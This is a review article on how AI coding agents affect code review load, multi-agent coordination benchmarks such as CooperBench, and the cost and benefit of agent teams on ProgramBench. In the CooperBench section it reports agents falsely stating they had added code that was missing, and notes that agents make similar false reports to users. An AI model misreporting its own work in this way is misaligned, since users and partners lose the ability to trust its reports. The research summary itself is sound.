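Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14, with 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that, after adopting agents, firms in the updated sample produced 44% more lines of code and 36% more pull requests but resolved 13.7% more issues, less than a third of the increase in code. Chen and Stratton call the increase in resolved issues borderline, but it is higher than the 12% they had ruled out in August, so headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But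 Not More Software* (2026) are out of date. The higher figure may be due to newer agents or to firms learning to use them better, though the change in the sample of firms could also have contributed.

### What happened in review

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the detailed figures from the August version. After firms adopted agents, average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. In the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took almost 60% longer.

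The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so bigger pull requests don't seem to be the explanation. Lines of code rose 30% and pull requests rose 23%, so each pull request had only about 6% more lines on average.

By a rough calculation, reviewers had 36% more rounds of review to do. There were 23% more pull requests, and the average number of rounds per pull request rose from 1.13 to 1.25, assuming that every pull request a reviewer sent back needed exactly one more round. The share of workers who review code rose by 14%, so if the workforce stayed the same size, each reviewer had about a fifth more rounds to do.

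Reviewers may be asking for more changes because agents' drafts are worse, or because reviewers have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages at the engineer's company, which now required a senior engineer to approve such code. Rules like this delay work done with agents, but if stricter review explains the extra requests, their number is a poor measure of how bad the drafts are. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking reviewers to judge code without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it.

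In the November version of the paper, bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra mistakes, and withdraws his earlier claim that most teams approve AI code without really reading it. This is reasonable, but bug reports would also have stayed flat if the AI drafts had no extra mistakes to catch. Woodruff adds that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

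### How drafts can fill up reviewers' time

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both how much code developers submit and how good it is. Both matter because every draft takes review time, and a draft that needs repair takes it more than once. The number of changes a team can finish is roughly

**finished changes = the smaller of *d* and *R* / *k***

where *d* is the number of changes submitted, *R* the number of review rounds the team can do, and *k* the average number of rounds per change. This is a simplification of their model, and the numbers below are invented.

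Suppose a team's reviewers can do 130 rounds of review a week. Before the team adopts agents, developers submit 100 changes a week, which need 1.2 rounds each. That takes 120 rounds, so the team finishes all 100 changes with 10 rounds to spare. With agents, developers submit 123 changes a week, which need 1.3 rounds each, or about 160 rounds. The reviewers can still do only 130, so the team finishes 100 changes, the same number as before, even though developers submit 23% more.

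This effect required both the increase in submissions and the shift in quality. If the team had submitted 123 changes of the old quality, it would have finished 108 of them. If it had submitted 100 changes of the new quality, the reviewers would have had just enough time for all of them.

The example also adds 23 unfinished changes to the backlog every week. A real team would keep the backlog from growing forever by abandoning some changes, or by spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Chen and Stratton's November estimates suggest that firms did the second, putting 23% less labor into coding and 43% more into review.

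Pipeline Mag argues that adding reviewers may be the wrong remedy if the problem is poor drafts. In the example, though, 30 more rounds a week would let the team finish all 123 changes, whatever the cause of the shortage. Better drafts would also work, but with 130 rounds the team could finish everything only if changes averaged at most 1.06 rounds each, so reviewers could send back only about one in 17.

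The harder problem is finding people who can do the extra reviews. In the November data, 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. The junior engineer in the study had only one senior colleague who could approve changes on the project, and that colleague looked at them about once a week. Hiring more junior engineers or using a faster agent would not have helped that project much.

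Chen and Stratton also used the model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, firms produce 58% more software by 2031. If it speeds up as much as coding does, they produce 341% more. These figures depend on how well the model holds for agents that don't exist yet, so they are more useful for showing how much review matters than as a forecast. Woodruff worries that managers who see them will be tempted to speed up review by weakening it, which would look the same as a real improvement in a chart of approval times.

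### Lighter review in projects without agents

Developers who work with agents might also become complacent and check less. Awan (2026) tested this by comparing 11 measures of the work of 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, both among these developers and among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

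Without the comparison group, the decline would have looked like an effect of agents. The comparison may be imperfect, however, because some of the 228 developers could have used AI tools that left no visible trace in their repositories. AI could then still have contributed to the decline in both groups.

After the firms adopted agents, developers did slightly better on all three measures of testing, and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Awan concludes that developers were not putting in less effort. More tests are useful whoever writes them. Longer descriptions are weaker evidence of effort, because agents easily produce long summaries, which are not always accurate.

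Chen and Stratton found slower reviews with more comments, while Awan found no clear effect of agents on review, although both subtract the changes that happened without agents. Company rules may be one reason for the difference. A firm can require a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code, whereas volunteers on a public project can ignore a pull request or accept it after a glance. Awan's groups were also much smaller, so a moderate effect would be harder to detect.

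### Agents as reviewers

If reviewers are short of time, agents could do some of the reviewing. Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools took part in only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of the comments, so people still did most of the reviewing.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of these, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. An agent that misunderstood something when writing code may repeat the misunderstanding when reviewing it, which is one argument for using a separate reviewing agent.

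CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Companies have more reason to buy its product if reviewers are scarce and agents check their own work, so these figures deserve some caution. Self-review by agents seldom replaces people entirely. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work in organizations that use both kinds of review.

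Manual review is not always thorough. Most respondents (58%) said reviewers understand what a change is for but not every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

Two thirds of respondents also said that pull requests had grown, which Chen and Stratton did not find. The results may differ because the survey is more recent and covers different companies, but the changes may also seem larger to respondents because there are more of them to read.

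Jellyfish reports a more encouraging result from its own engineers. Those who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot more than doubled their number of pull requests, and reviewers asked for 39% fewer changes. But their pull requests were 82% smaller than those of colleagues who did not use it. If Bugbot caused that entire difference in size, twice as many pull requests would contain only 36% as much code, so the doubling does not mean the team built twice as much software. The real benefit may well be that smaller changes are easier to review.

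Pull requests are nevertheless a popular measure of productivity. Jellyfish's *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation* recommends starting with how many pull requests the average engineer merges per week, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set out to double that number. By such a measure, agents could appear to raise productivity by a fifth or more at a firm that finishes hardly any more work.

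### Gains in delivered software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, also found that agents increase delivered software by much less than they increase code. According to Pipeline Mag, autonomous agents raised commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%. The increase in releases is still substantial, and larger than any Chen and Stratton found for finished work.

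However, a release is only a published version, which may go unused. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Their data cover public projects, not companies' internal software, where review may work very differently (Quartz, 2026). The data also come from the early months of autonomous agents, and some of the code may have shipped later.

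Demirer and colleagues explain the gap in a similar way to Chen and Stratton, with human work at the later stages limiting what faster coding can achieve. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. In the simplest version of such a model, with AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equally important, output is

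**Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

If AI effort and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling AI effort raises output to 1.21, and unlimited AI effort raises it only to 1.26 if human effort doesn't increase. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, and the 1.26 limit would change if agents took over some of the reviewing.

Company data suggest a similar gap, though they are weaker evidence. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani) cites figures from the analytics company GitClear showing about four times as much code for about 12% more delivered value. GitClear's Bill Harding acknowledges that some of the 12% arises because stronger developers were more likely to use AI. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on 22 million automated runs from August 2026. It appeared in a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software.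 Teams had recovered from many of the broken builds from the start of the year, and their automated checks ran faster. On a typical day, they had 40% more runs on unfinished lines of work than in the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering faster.

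## Two agents changing the same code

A reviewer can judge one pull request on its own, but when several agents work on a project at once, their changes also have to fit together. Each agent makes small decisions that its instructions don't cover, such as what to name a function or how to treat an empty order. Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents working in parallel make incompatible decisions because they cannot see one another's choices. Yan works at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, and advised developers in June 2025 to use a single agent that works through the steps in order.

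Suppose one agent adds refunds to the web shop's orders page while another builds the export button. Both features use a function that returns an order's total. The refunds agent changes it to return cents instead of dollars, because whole numbers avoid rounding errors, and adjusts the page to match. The export agent still has the old copy, so it writes the function's result straight into the spreadsheet. Each agent's tests pass, and because the agents edited different files, their changes combine without a warning. A customer who paid $49.99 then downloads a file that lists the order at $4,999.

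Giving both agents the full original request would not prevent this, because nobody mentioned cents in it. Yan recommended that agents share complete records of their work, but when two agents run at the same time, neither can see what the other is about to decide. Yan also doubted that agents in 2025 could reliably settle such conflicts by talking to each other.

### Pairs of agents against one agent

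*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task combines two small features, averaging 52 changed lines each. The researchers wrote joint solutions to show that the features are compatible. But the features touch overlapping code, and the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks.

Two agents running the same model each had one feature to implement in a separate copy of the project. They couldn't see each other's files but could exchange messages, which appeared in the recipient's context at its next step. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features.

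When both agents had finished, a program combined their changes. It first tried the standard merge in Git, the usual software for tracking code changes. This merge fails if both agents edited the same lines. If it did not produce working code, the program kept both agents' versions of the conflicting lines. As a last resort, it used a small language model trained to clean up trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the hidden tests for both features.

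GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of the tasks alone and 28% as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47% alone and 26% as a pair. Khatua and colleagues report a success rate of about 25% for pairs, roughly half the solo rate, but by their own counts pairs succeeded at 55% to 58% of the solo rate.

In the version of the study published in October, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone, so a lack of coding skill does not fully explain the gap. Pairs of human developers working under the same restrictions solved 9 out of 10 tasks, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents, so the restrictions do not make the tasks impossible.

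On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this drop is to be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If features passed independently, 69% for two would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

### Why messages did not help

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet pairs that could send messages succeeded no more often than pairs that could not. The results for GPT-5 show why:

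| How the program combined the changes | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard merge only | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Also keeping both versions of disputed lines | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Also using the cleanup model | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, but the program could repair most of those conflicts anyway. The remaining failures were about what the code should do. In one task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. The two agents in the web shop could likewise disagree about cents even if they divided up the files perfectly.

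Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong between the agents. In 42% they found a failure of *expectation*, in which an agent knew its partner's plan but did not take it into account. One agent was told exactly where its partner would insert some code and carried on as if that code would not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes another exchange, in which an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part. The partner got that part wrong, and the tests failed.

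Another 32% were failures of *commitment*. For example, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Agents make similar false reports to users, who can check the code, but the partner here had no access to it. The remaining 26% were failures of *communication*, as when one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

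Pairs that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others. Sending a plan early might therefore reduce conflicts, although the pairs that did so may also have had clearer tasks.

### Newer models and closer coordination

CooperBench is deliberately hard for parallel agents. The features overlap, no main agent coordinates the work, and neither agent can see the other's code. A developer who knew about the overlap would probably not split the work this way. The models tested are also several generations old.

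Some of the tasks are also faulty. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the 652 because the hidden tests contradicted the instructions or required something the instructions left open. In nine tasks, for example, a setting is named "compress" in the instructions and "compression" in the tests. They made these exclusions while testing their own system, which had failed 123 of the excluded tasks and passed 21, so the scores on the remaining tasks may overstate its ability. But faulty tasks do not explain why pairs do worse. With GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, one agent beat two by 5 percentage points on all the tasks and by 7 after the exclusions.

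Three later comparisons used newer models. The CooperBench project (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 50 of its benchmark's tasks in May. Du and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 new tasks. In these new tasks, two developers with separate requests each send an agent to the same project. In *contradictory* tasks, both requests change the same piece of code, and two correct solutions cannot simply be merged. In *complementary* tasks, one agent's code has to work with the other's.

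| Model and tasks | One agent | Two in parallel | Two with closer coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 50 CooperBench tasks | 51% | 27% | 62% to 70% (a lead agent merges the work) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 CooperBench tasks | 55% | 28% | 60% (software enforces shared rules) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 50 contradictory tasks | 62% | 20% | 54% (agents take turns) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 35 complementary tasks | 86% | 63% | 77% (agents take turns) |

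Newer models still have this problem. GPT-5.5 pairs that could only exchange messages did about half as well as a single agent, much like GPT-5 pairs. Mediratta and colleagues also found a large gap on contradictory tasks with three other models. They chose tasks that would make agents clash, so their figures measure how well agents handle a clash, not how often one occurs in ordinary projects.

Two GPT-5.5 agents succeeded on 56% of the 50 tasks when they could fetch each other's changes through Git, up from 27%. On the full benchmark, CooperBench found that such pairs still did slightly worse than a single agent, succeeding on 51% of tasks compared with 56%. In about a third of the tasks, both agents ended up with identical code, often because they had copied each other's work and lost one of the features.

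A pair with a lead agent did better, scoring 61% on the full benchmark. The lead built one feature, merged the other agent's work into its own and ran the tests again. The pair took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent, because the lead kept working for about two minutes after its partner had finished. The advantage may depend on the program that runs the model. With a different program, a pair with a lead beat a single agent by only 2 points on the 50 tasks, well within the 7 points of noise that CooperBench estimates for a sample that small.

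Du and colleagues had agents propose rules after they ran into problems, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes a shared interface. Software then enforced the rules the agents adopted. Pairs using this system solved 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs and 26 for one agent. The improvement over ordinary pairs is large, but a two-task difference is too small to show that pairs using the system are better than a single agent.

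Having the agents take turns is simpler. In Mediratta and colleagues' test, the second agent started from the first one's finished code. This used about as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as running both agents in parallel without messages, but it takes longer because the second agent has to wait. The second agent still overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), the first agent also passed on a small test of its feature, which the second had to keep passing. On 14 closely connected tasks, this raised successes from 5 to 8, but on another 14, where the second agent had not been breaking the first one's work, successes fell from 9 to 8.

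Claude Opus 4.8 communicated better than the models in the first CooperBench study. On contradictory tasks, 88% of conversations dealt with the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But the agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code worked on its own, but there was no working way to combine them.

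When each agent also received the other's request word for word, success rose to 56% on contradictory tasks and 83% on complementary ones, close to the rates for one agent. This supports Yan's advice to share context. However, the pair used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent on the contradictory tasks, and in 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew.

A developer with two requests that touch the same code is therefore better off giving both to one agent, or finishing the first before starting the second. Two agents that only exchange messages are likely to produce code that has to be repaired by a person or agent who understands both changes.

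### One agent writes and others advise

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still considered it mostly impractical for agents to write in parallel, but reported that extra agents help when they advise and only one agent writes.

Cognition's main example is Devin Review, an agent that checks the code Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. If the findings are correct, Devin's first drafts contain more than one severe bug each on average. The two agents go back and forth and fix most of the bugs before a person opens the pull request.

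Yan found that this works best when the reviewer starts with a *fresh context*, without the coding agent's history. After hours of work, a coding agent has a long context full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and models tend to reason less well as their context grows. A fresh reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. It can also question something the coding agent accepted because the user asked for it. For example, a reviewer that sees only the export code might flag that nothing checks whose orders the customer is downloading.

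The coding agent then has to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on, because the reviewer does not know what the user wanted. The reviewer may report that cancelled orders are missing, for example, when the user had asked to leave them out. If the coding agent acts on every finding, the two agents can loop endlessly or start doing work that nobody requested.

The bug figures come from a company that sells both the coding agent and the reviewer. Yan gives no figures on how often the reviewer raises false alarms or misses bugs, how fresh and shared contexts compare, or whether people spend less time on review afterwards.

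In a second arrangement, the agent doing the work consults another strong model when it gets stuck. Cognition first tried this with its own fast, cheap model, SWE-1.5, which could ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help. This did not work well because the weaker model was bad at judging when it needed help and what to ask. Yan reports better results in the hardest cases when Claude and GPT models consult each other, but again gives no figures. One model may be better at debugging and another at writing tests. Passing on the whole context worked better than letting the first model choose what to share.

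Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among child agents and combine their results. The children write code too, so this fits the single-writer rule only if the manager gives them parts that barely overlap. Yan admits that making this coherent took a lot of work. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they did not know well, and assumed that the children could see information that only the manager had. The children did not pass on discoveries by default either. If one of them switched the shop's totals to cents, the child building the export would not find out unless Cognition's engineers had designed the system to tell it.

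## One agent against a team of agents on whole programs

A CooperBench task contains two small features that overlap, so splitting it between two agents helps little. A team is more likely to help on a job with hours of separable work, such as building a whole program from scratch. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested this, and in both, teams usually scored higher than single agents. But the teams used several times as much computation, and a single agent with the same amount might have done just as well.

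### Why cost has to be counted

Suppose a single agent builds the web shop's export feature for $1 and passes 80% of a set of checks, while a team costs $4 and passes 85%. The shop's owner could instead have spent the extra $3 on the single agent, by having it test its work for longer or attempt the job four times. If that would have raised its result to 87%, the team was a poor use of the money.

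Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, define a team's efficiency as the score it adds per extra dollar:

**efficiency = (team score − solo score) / (team cost − solo cost)**

In the example, the team adds 5 points for $3, or 1.7 points per dollar. Spending the same $3 on the single agent would add 7 points, or 2.3 per dollar. These costs cover only the tokens that the models process.

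### Building a program under hidden tests

Both studies used ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks. In each task, the agent gets an existing program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video. The rules forbid looking up the original code or building a wrapper around the original program. Hidden tests compare the new program's behavior with the original's.

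The agent can also check its work by giving the original program and its own version the same input and comparing the results. Few real projects have such a reference, and NL2Repo, the other benchmark, doesn't provide one. There, the agent must write a Python library from a written description that includes function names and usage examples. In both benchmarks, the agent must judge for itself when the program is finished.

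### Small gains on randomly drawn tasks

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single Codex agent with a main agent that could hand work to up to 20 subagents at once. The comparison used 30 tasks drawn at random from each benchmark, ten from each of three difficulty levels. The main agent chose how to delegate, and a run ended when the agent declared the work finished or after four hours. Almost no run passes every test on the hard tasks, so the score is the share of hidden tests passed.

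| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents raised scores by 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The costs for the two newest models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect how many tokens the agents used. The gain is small compared with chance variation. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 ProgramBench tasks, subagents helped in one comparison and hurt when the researchers repeated it, or the reverse. More than half of the largest gain comes from a single task, on which the lone agent scored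 13% and the team scored 88%. All four rows show a gain, so subagents probably help a little on average, but a developer can't count on them to help with any particular program.

At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, after each had spent $3, the single agent had passed 68% of the tests and the team did not yet have a working program. The team scored higher only at a budget of about $23 per task, roughly four times the single agent's average spending.

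Teams were not reliably faster either. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, both setups took about 40 minutes. On NL2Repo, the team finished in 19 minutes, compared with 27 for the single agent. After five minutes, the team had passed 47% of the tests and the single agent 17%. NL2Repo's tests check each part of a library separately, so parts that subagents write in parallel can pass early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, which works only after the main agent has connected the parts.

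Teams did worse when their subagents used a much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These teams scored about 2 points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

### More checking, with or without subagents

On ProgramBench, subagents helped most on hard tasks. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues first examined how single agents stop on those tasks. In all 17 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol that they read by hand, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. When rebuilding gittype, a typing game for programmers, the agent compared its version with the original by combining each program's normal output and error messages into one text. So it never noticed that the original sends error messages through a separate channel, and dozens of hidden tests failed for that reason alone.

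If subagents help mainly because they check more, a single agent that checks more should catch up. The researchers tested this by adding a short instruction to the task. It told the agent to try out all of the original program's commands and options before writing any code, record the results, and compare its own program with them before finishing. The effect was largest on atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases:

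| Setup on atlas | GPT-5.6 Sol: score | Cost | GPT-6.1 Sol: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47% | $2.2 | 88% | $4.7 |
| One agent with the added instruction | 75% | $3.8 | 88% | $5.0 |
| Main agent with subagents | 77% | $31.0 | 90% | $11.7 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents added about one point per extra dollar, and the instruction added about 17. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did with subagents, and adding subagents raised the score by only 2 points, or a third of a point per extra dollar.

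Atlas is an extreme case. Across 16 hard tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents added a mean of 8.8 points and a median of 4.9, while the instruction added a mean of 6.7 and a median of 1.3. The instruction appears to recover most of the benefit of subagents by the mean, but much less by the median. It made a large difference on atlas and a few similar tasks, and added about three points or less on nine of the 15 tasks with scores.

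The instruction also failed to help when the same model ran in dsh, an agent program from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where the score on atlas stayed at 50%. Four hard NL2Repo tasks have no original program to try out, so Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the description instead. This lowered its score on all four, in one case from 70% to 44%. Subagents raised the score on three of the four by 6 to 10 points.

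With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams compared the two programs directly about as often as single agents did, with a median of 17 comparisons against 15. In one set of 30 runs, only 2 of 331 subagents wrote any of the program's code. The rest tried out the original program and reported how it behaved, which "checking" may not quite describe. The benefit may therefore come as much from what the main agent learns before writing as from errors it catches afterwards.

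It is too early to say that better models make teams unnecessary. Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents become less useful as single agents improve. Over the 16 hard tasks, the average gain from using subagents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which works for about twice as long before it stops. But among the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points. The average fell largely for two reasons. The 16 tasks include atlas and three similar tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped far too early. Also, one GPT-6.1 Sol team scored 28 points below the single agent because a subagent's code made part of the program wait 30 seconds on every call.

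Agents need less help of either kind when they can check their own progress. For the NL2Repo library sqlparse, the researchers gave agents 93 of the 461 normally hidden tests and scored their code on the rest. The single agent passed 87%, and two teams passed 86% and 87%. Without the visible tests, single agents averaged 72% and teams 82%. This is only one task, but it suggests that a developer who has a good set of tests has less to gain from a team.

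### Long runs and fresh context

An agent that stops too early can be told to continue. Lyu and colleagues did this on three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays changes to code; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. Each time an agent stopped, they told it to keep going until its time ran out. Single agents had up to 20 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams usually had four hours, because they spend money faster, and their main agents were told to use subagents aggressively. The table shows how many points the team was ahead of or behind the single agent after both had spent the same amount of money.

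| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| delta | 9 ahead | 10 ahead |
| lightningcss | 2 ahead | 1 ahead |
| solar | 11 behind | 7 behind |

Here a team sometimes did better for the same money. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent was slightly ahead until both had spent about $100, but then it slowed down. At $260, the single agent scored 75% and the team 84%. The researchers let the team continue, and it reached 92% after spending $1,201. But delta is not a typical task, because they picked it for having the lowest single-agent score and the largest gain from subagents at the time. The differences on lightningcss are small enough to be due to chance.

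One possible reason for the slowdown is the single agent's long context. A subagent starts with an empty context, as does the separate reviewing agent that Yan recommends. To test whether context length matters, Lyu and colleagues took the code that single agents had written after 8 to 12 hours and continued the work either in the same session or by starting a new session with an empty context every three hours.

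The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour on all three tasks with both models, but in five of the six cases the two approaches ended up close together. The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. The old session's notes listed one open problem, the coloring of code in different programming languages, and 52 of its 55 comparisons in the next hour were about that. Only one of the 173 failing tests involved code coloring, and the agent made no progress. Two fresh sessions read the manual, tried many other features and passed 19 and 48 more tests within the hour.

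After $153 of total spending on delta, the single agent had reached 92% and 89% in the two series where it restarted with fresh sessions, and 83% where it kept its old session. The team had reached 90%, so one agent with an occasional restart did as well as a team. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, single agents stayed 5 to 9 points behind the team on delta whether they restarted or not.

### Modular code and code that breaks

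The third possible explanation is that teams divide their code better. On delta, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent working alone wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The team split its code across 22 files, none with more than 12% of the lines, which is closer to how the original program's developers organized theirs. An agent can change a small, separate file with less risk to the rest of the program.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the researchers only observed the difference and did not test it, for example by telling a single agent to use many files. On lightningcss with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent also put everything in one file and still ended level with the team. Across 20 tasks that ran until the agent stopped by itself, the number of extra files a team wrote had almost no correlation with the number of extra points it scored (0.10). The team's instructions to split up the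 work and test each part could also have helped on their own. On delta, a single agent with the same instructions gained about 3.5 of the 13.8 points by which teams led after four hours.

Dividing the code creates problems even when no two agents edit the same lines. On solar, the main agent added a check to code that every input passes through, and the check rejected valid programs with more than one line. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and missed the error. In an extra experiment with the programming language Lua, subagents wrote nine standard libraries, but no agent wrote a core mechanism that some of the libraries depended on. The single agent scored 95% and the team 90%, though the single agent had twice as long. Two of 30 long team runs ended with a program that could not be built, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

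### The same comparison with Claude

Lyu and colleagues repeated part of the study with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code to see whether the results depend on OpenAI's models and tools. They used ten random tasks from each benchmark. On ProgramBench, the single agent scored 90.7% and the team scored 95.5%, at 3.1 times the cost. The gain came from three tasks, delta, solar and lightningcss, where the team scored 13 to 19 points higher. On the other seven tasks, the two setups scored within two points of each other.

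On NL2Repo, the team scored lower than the single agent, 90.5% against 94.4%, because it left out two helper functions on one task. Without that task, the team averaged 94.5% and the single agent 94.0%. Each setup ran only once per task, so these results mainly show that the pattern isn't specific to Codex.

Claude's subagents often wrote code, unlike those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The single agent again sometimes stopped early. On atlas, it stopped after an hour at 82%, then reached 92% in a run where it was told to try out the original program first. But it also reached 92% in another run without that instruction, where it kept working, so the instruction may not have caused the improvement.

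Teams saved time in six shorter comparisons on delta and solar. The team was ahead after two hours in every comparison, and the single agent needed about four hours to reach a similar score on average. Over the first two hours, a team cost about 1.8 times as much as a single agent. The extra cost may be reasonable for someone in a hurry, even if the program ends up no better.

### Which part of the work to delegate

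Samway and colleagues built a system in which a lead agent could delegate planning, writing code, testing, or all three, and ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The table shows the results when the lead waited for its workers. All of these agents had detailed instructions to plan, then write code, then test.

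| Work that the lead delegated | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (one agent) | 57.7% | $0.38 |
| Planning | 63.4% | $1.12 |
| Writing code | 59.6% | $0.78 |
| Testing | 60.0% | $1.07 |
| All three | 63.1% | $2.29 |

Planning here includes trying out the original program. Delegating only this stage worked as well as delegating everything, at half the cost. It raised the score from 57.7 to 63.4 and the cost per task from $0.38 to $1.12, a gain of 7.7 points per extra dollar, compared with 2.8 for delegating everything. (Samway and colleagues report these rates as 3.8 and 1.4 points per $100 because they divide by the extra cost of all 200 tasks.) This fits Lyu and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's main agent used its subagents almost entirely to explore the original program.

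Detailed instructions were again a cheaper way to improve the score than using a team. A single agent without them scored 52.1% for $0.24, and adding them raised the score by 5.6 points and the cost by 14 cents. A team without them, whose lead kept working while its workers did, scored 55.9% for $0.91, so it cost more and scored lower than the single agent with the instructions.

Samway and colleagues then kept GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead but used Luna, whose tokens cost about a twentieth as much, for the workers. With Luna workers as planners, the team got 47.5% of the benefit of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers were the programmers, the team scored about 56%, less than the single agent. A lead can check a planner's report against the original program, but it has to build on a programmer's code.

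The planning result is good, but its most striking figure is sensitive to small changes in cost. Samway and colleagues calculate that cheap planners were 13 times as cost-efficient as expensive ones when the lead waited for them. But the cheap planners added only about two cents to the cost of each task, so another two cents would halve that ratio. The result also conflicts with that of Lyu and colleagues, whose teams with Luna subagents did worse than a single agent. In that study, the main agent decided what to delegate, and the single agent was much stronger to begin with, so a weak helper had less to add.

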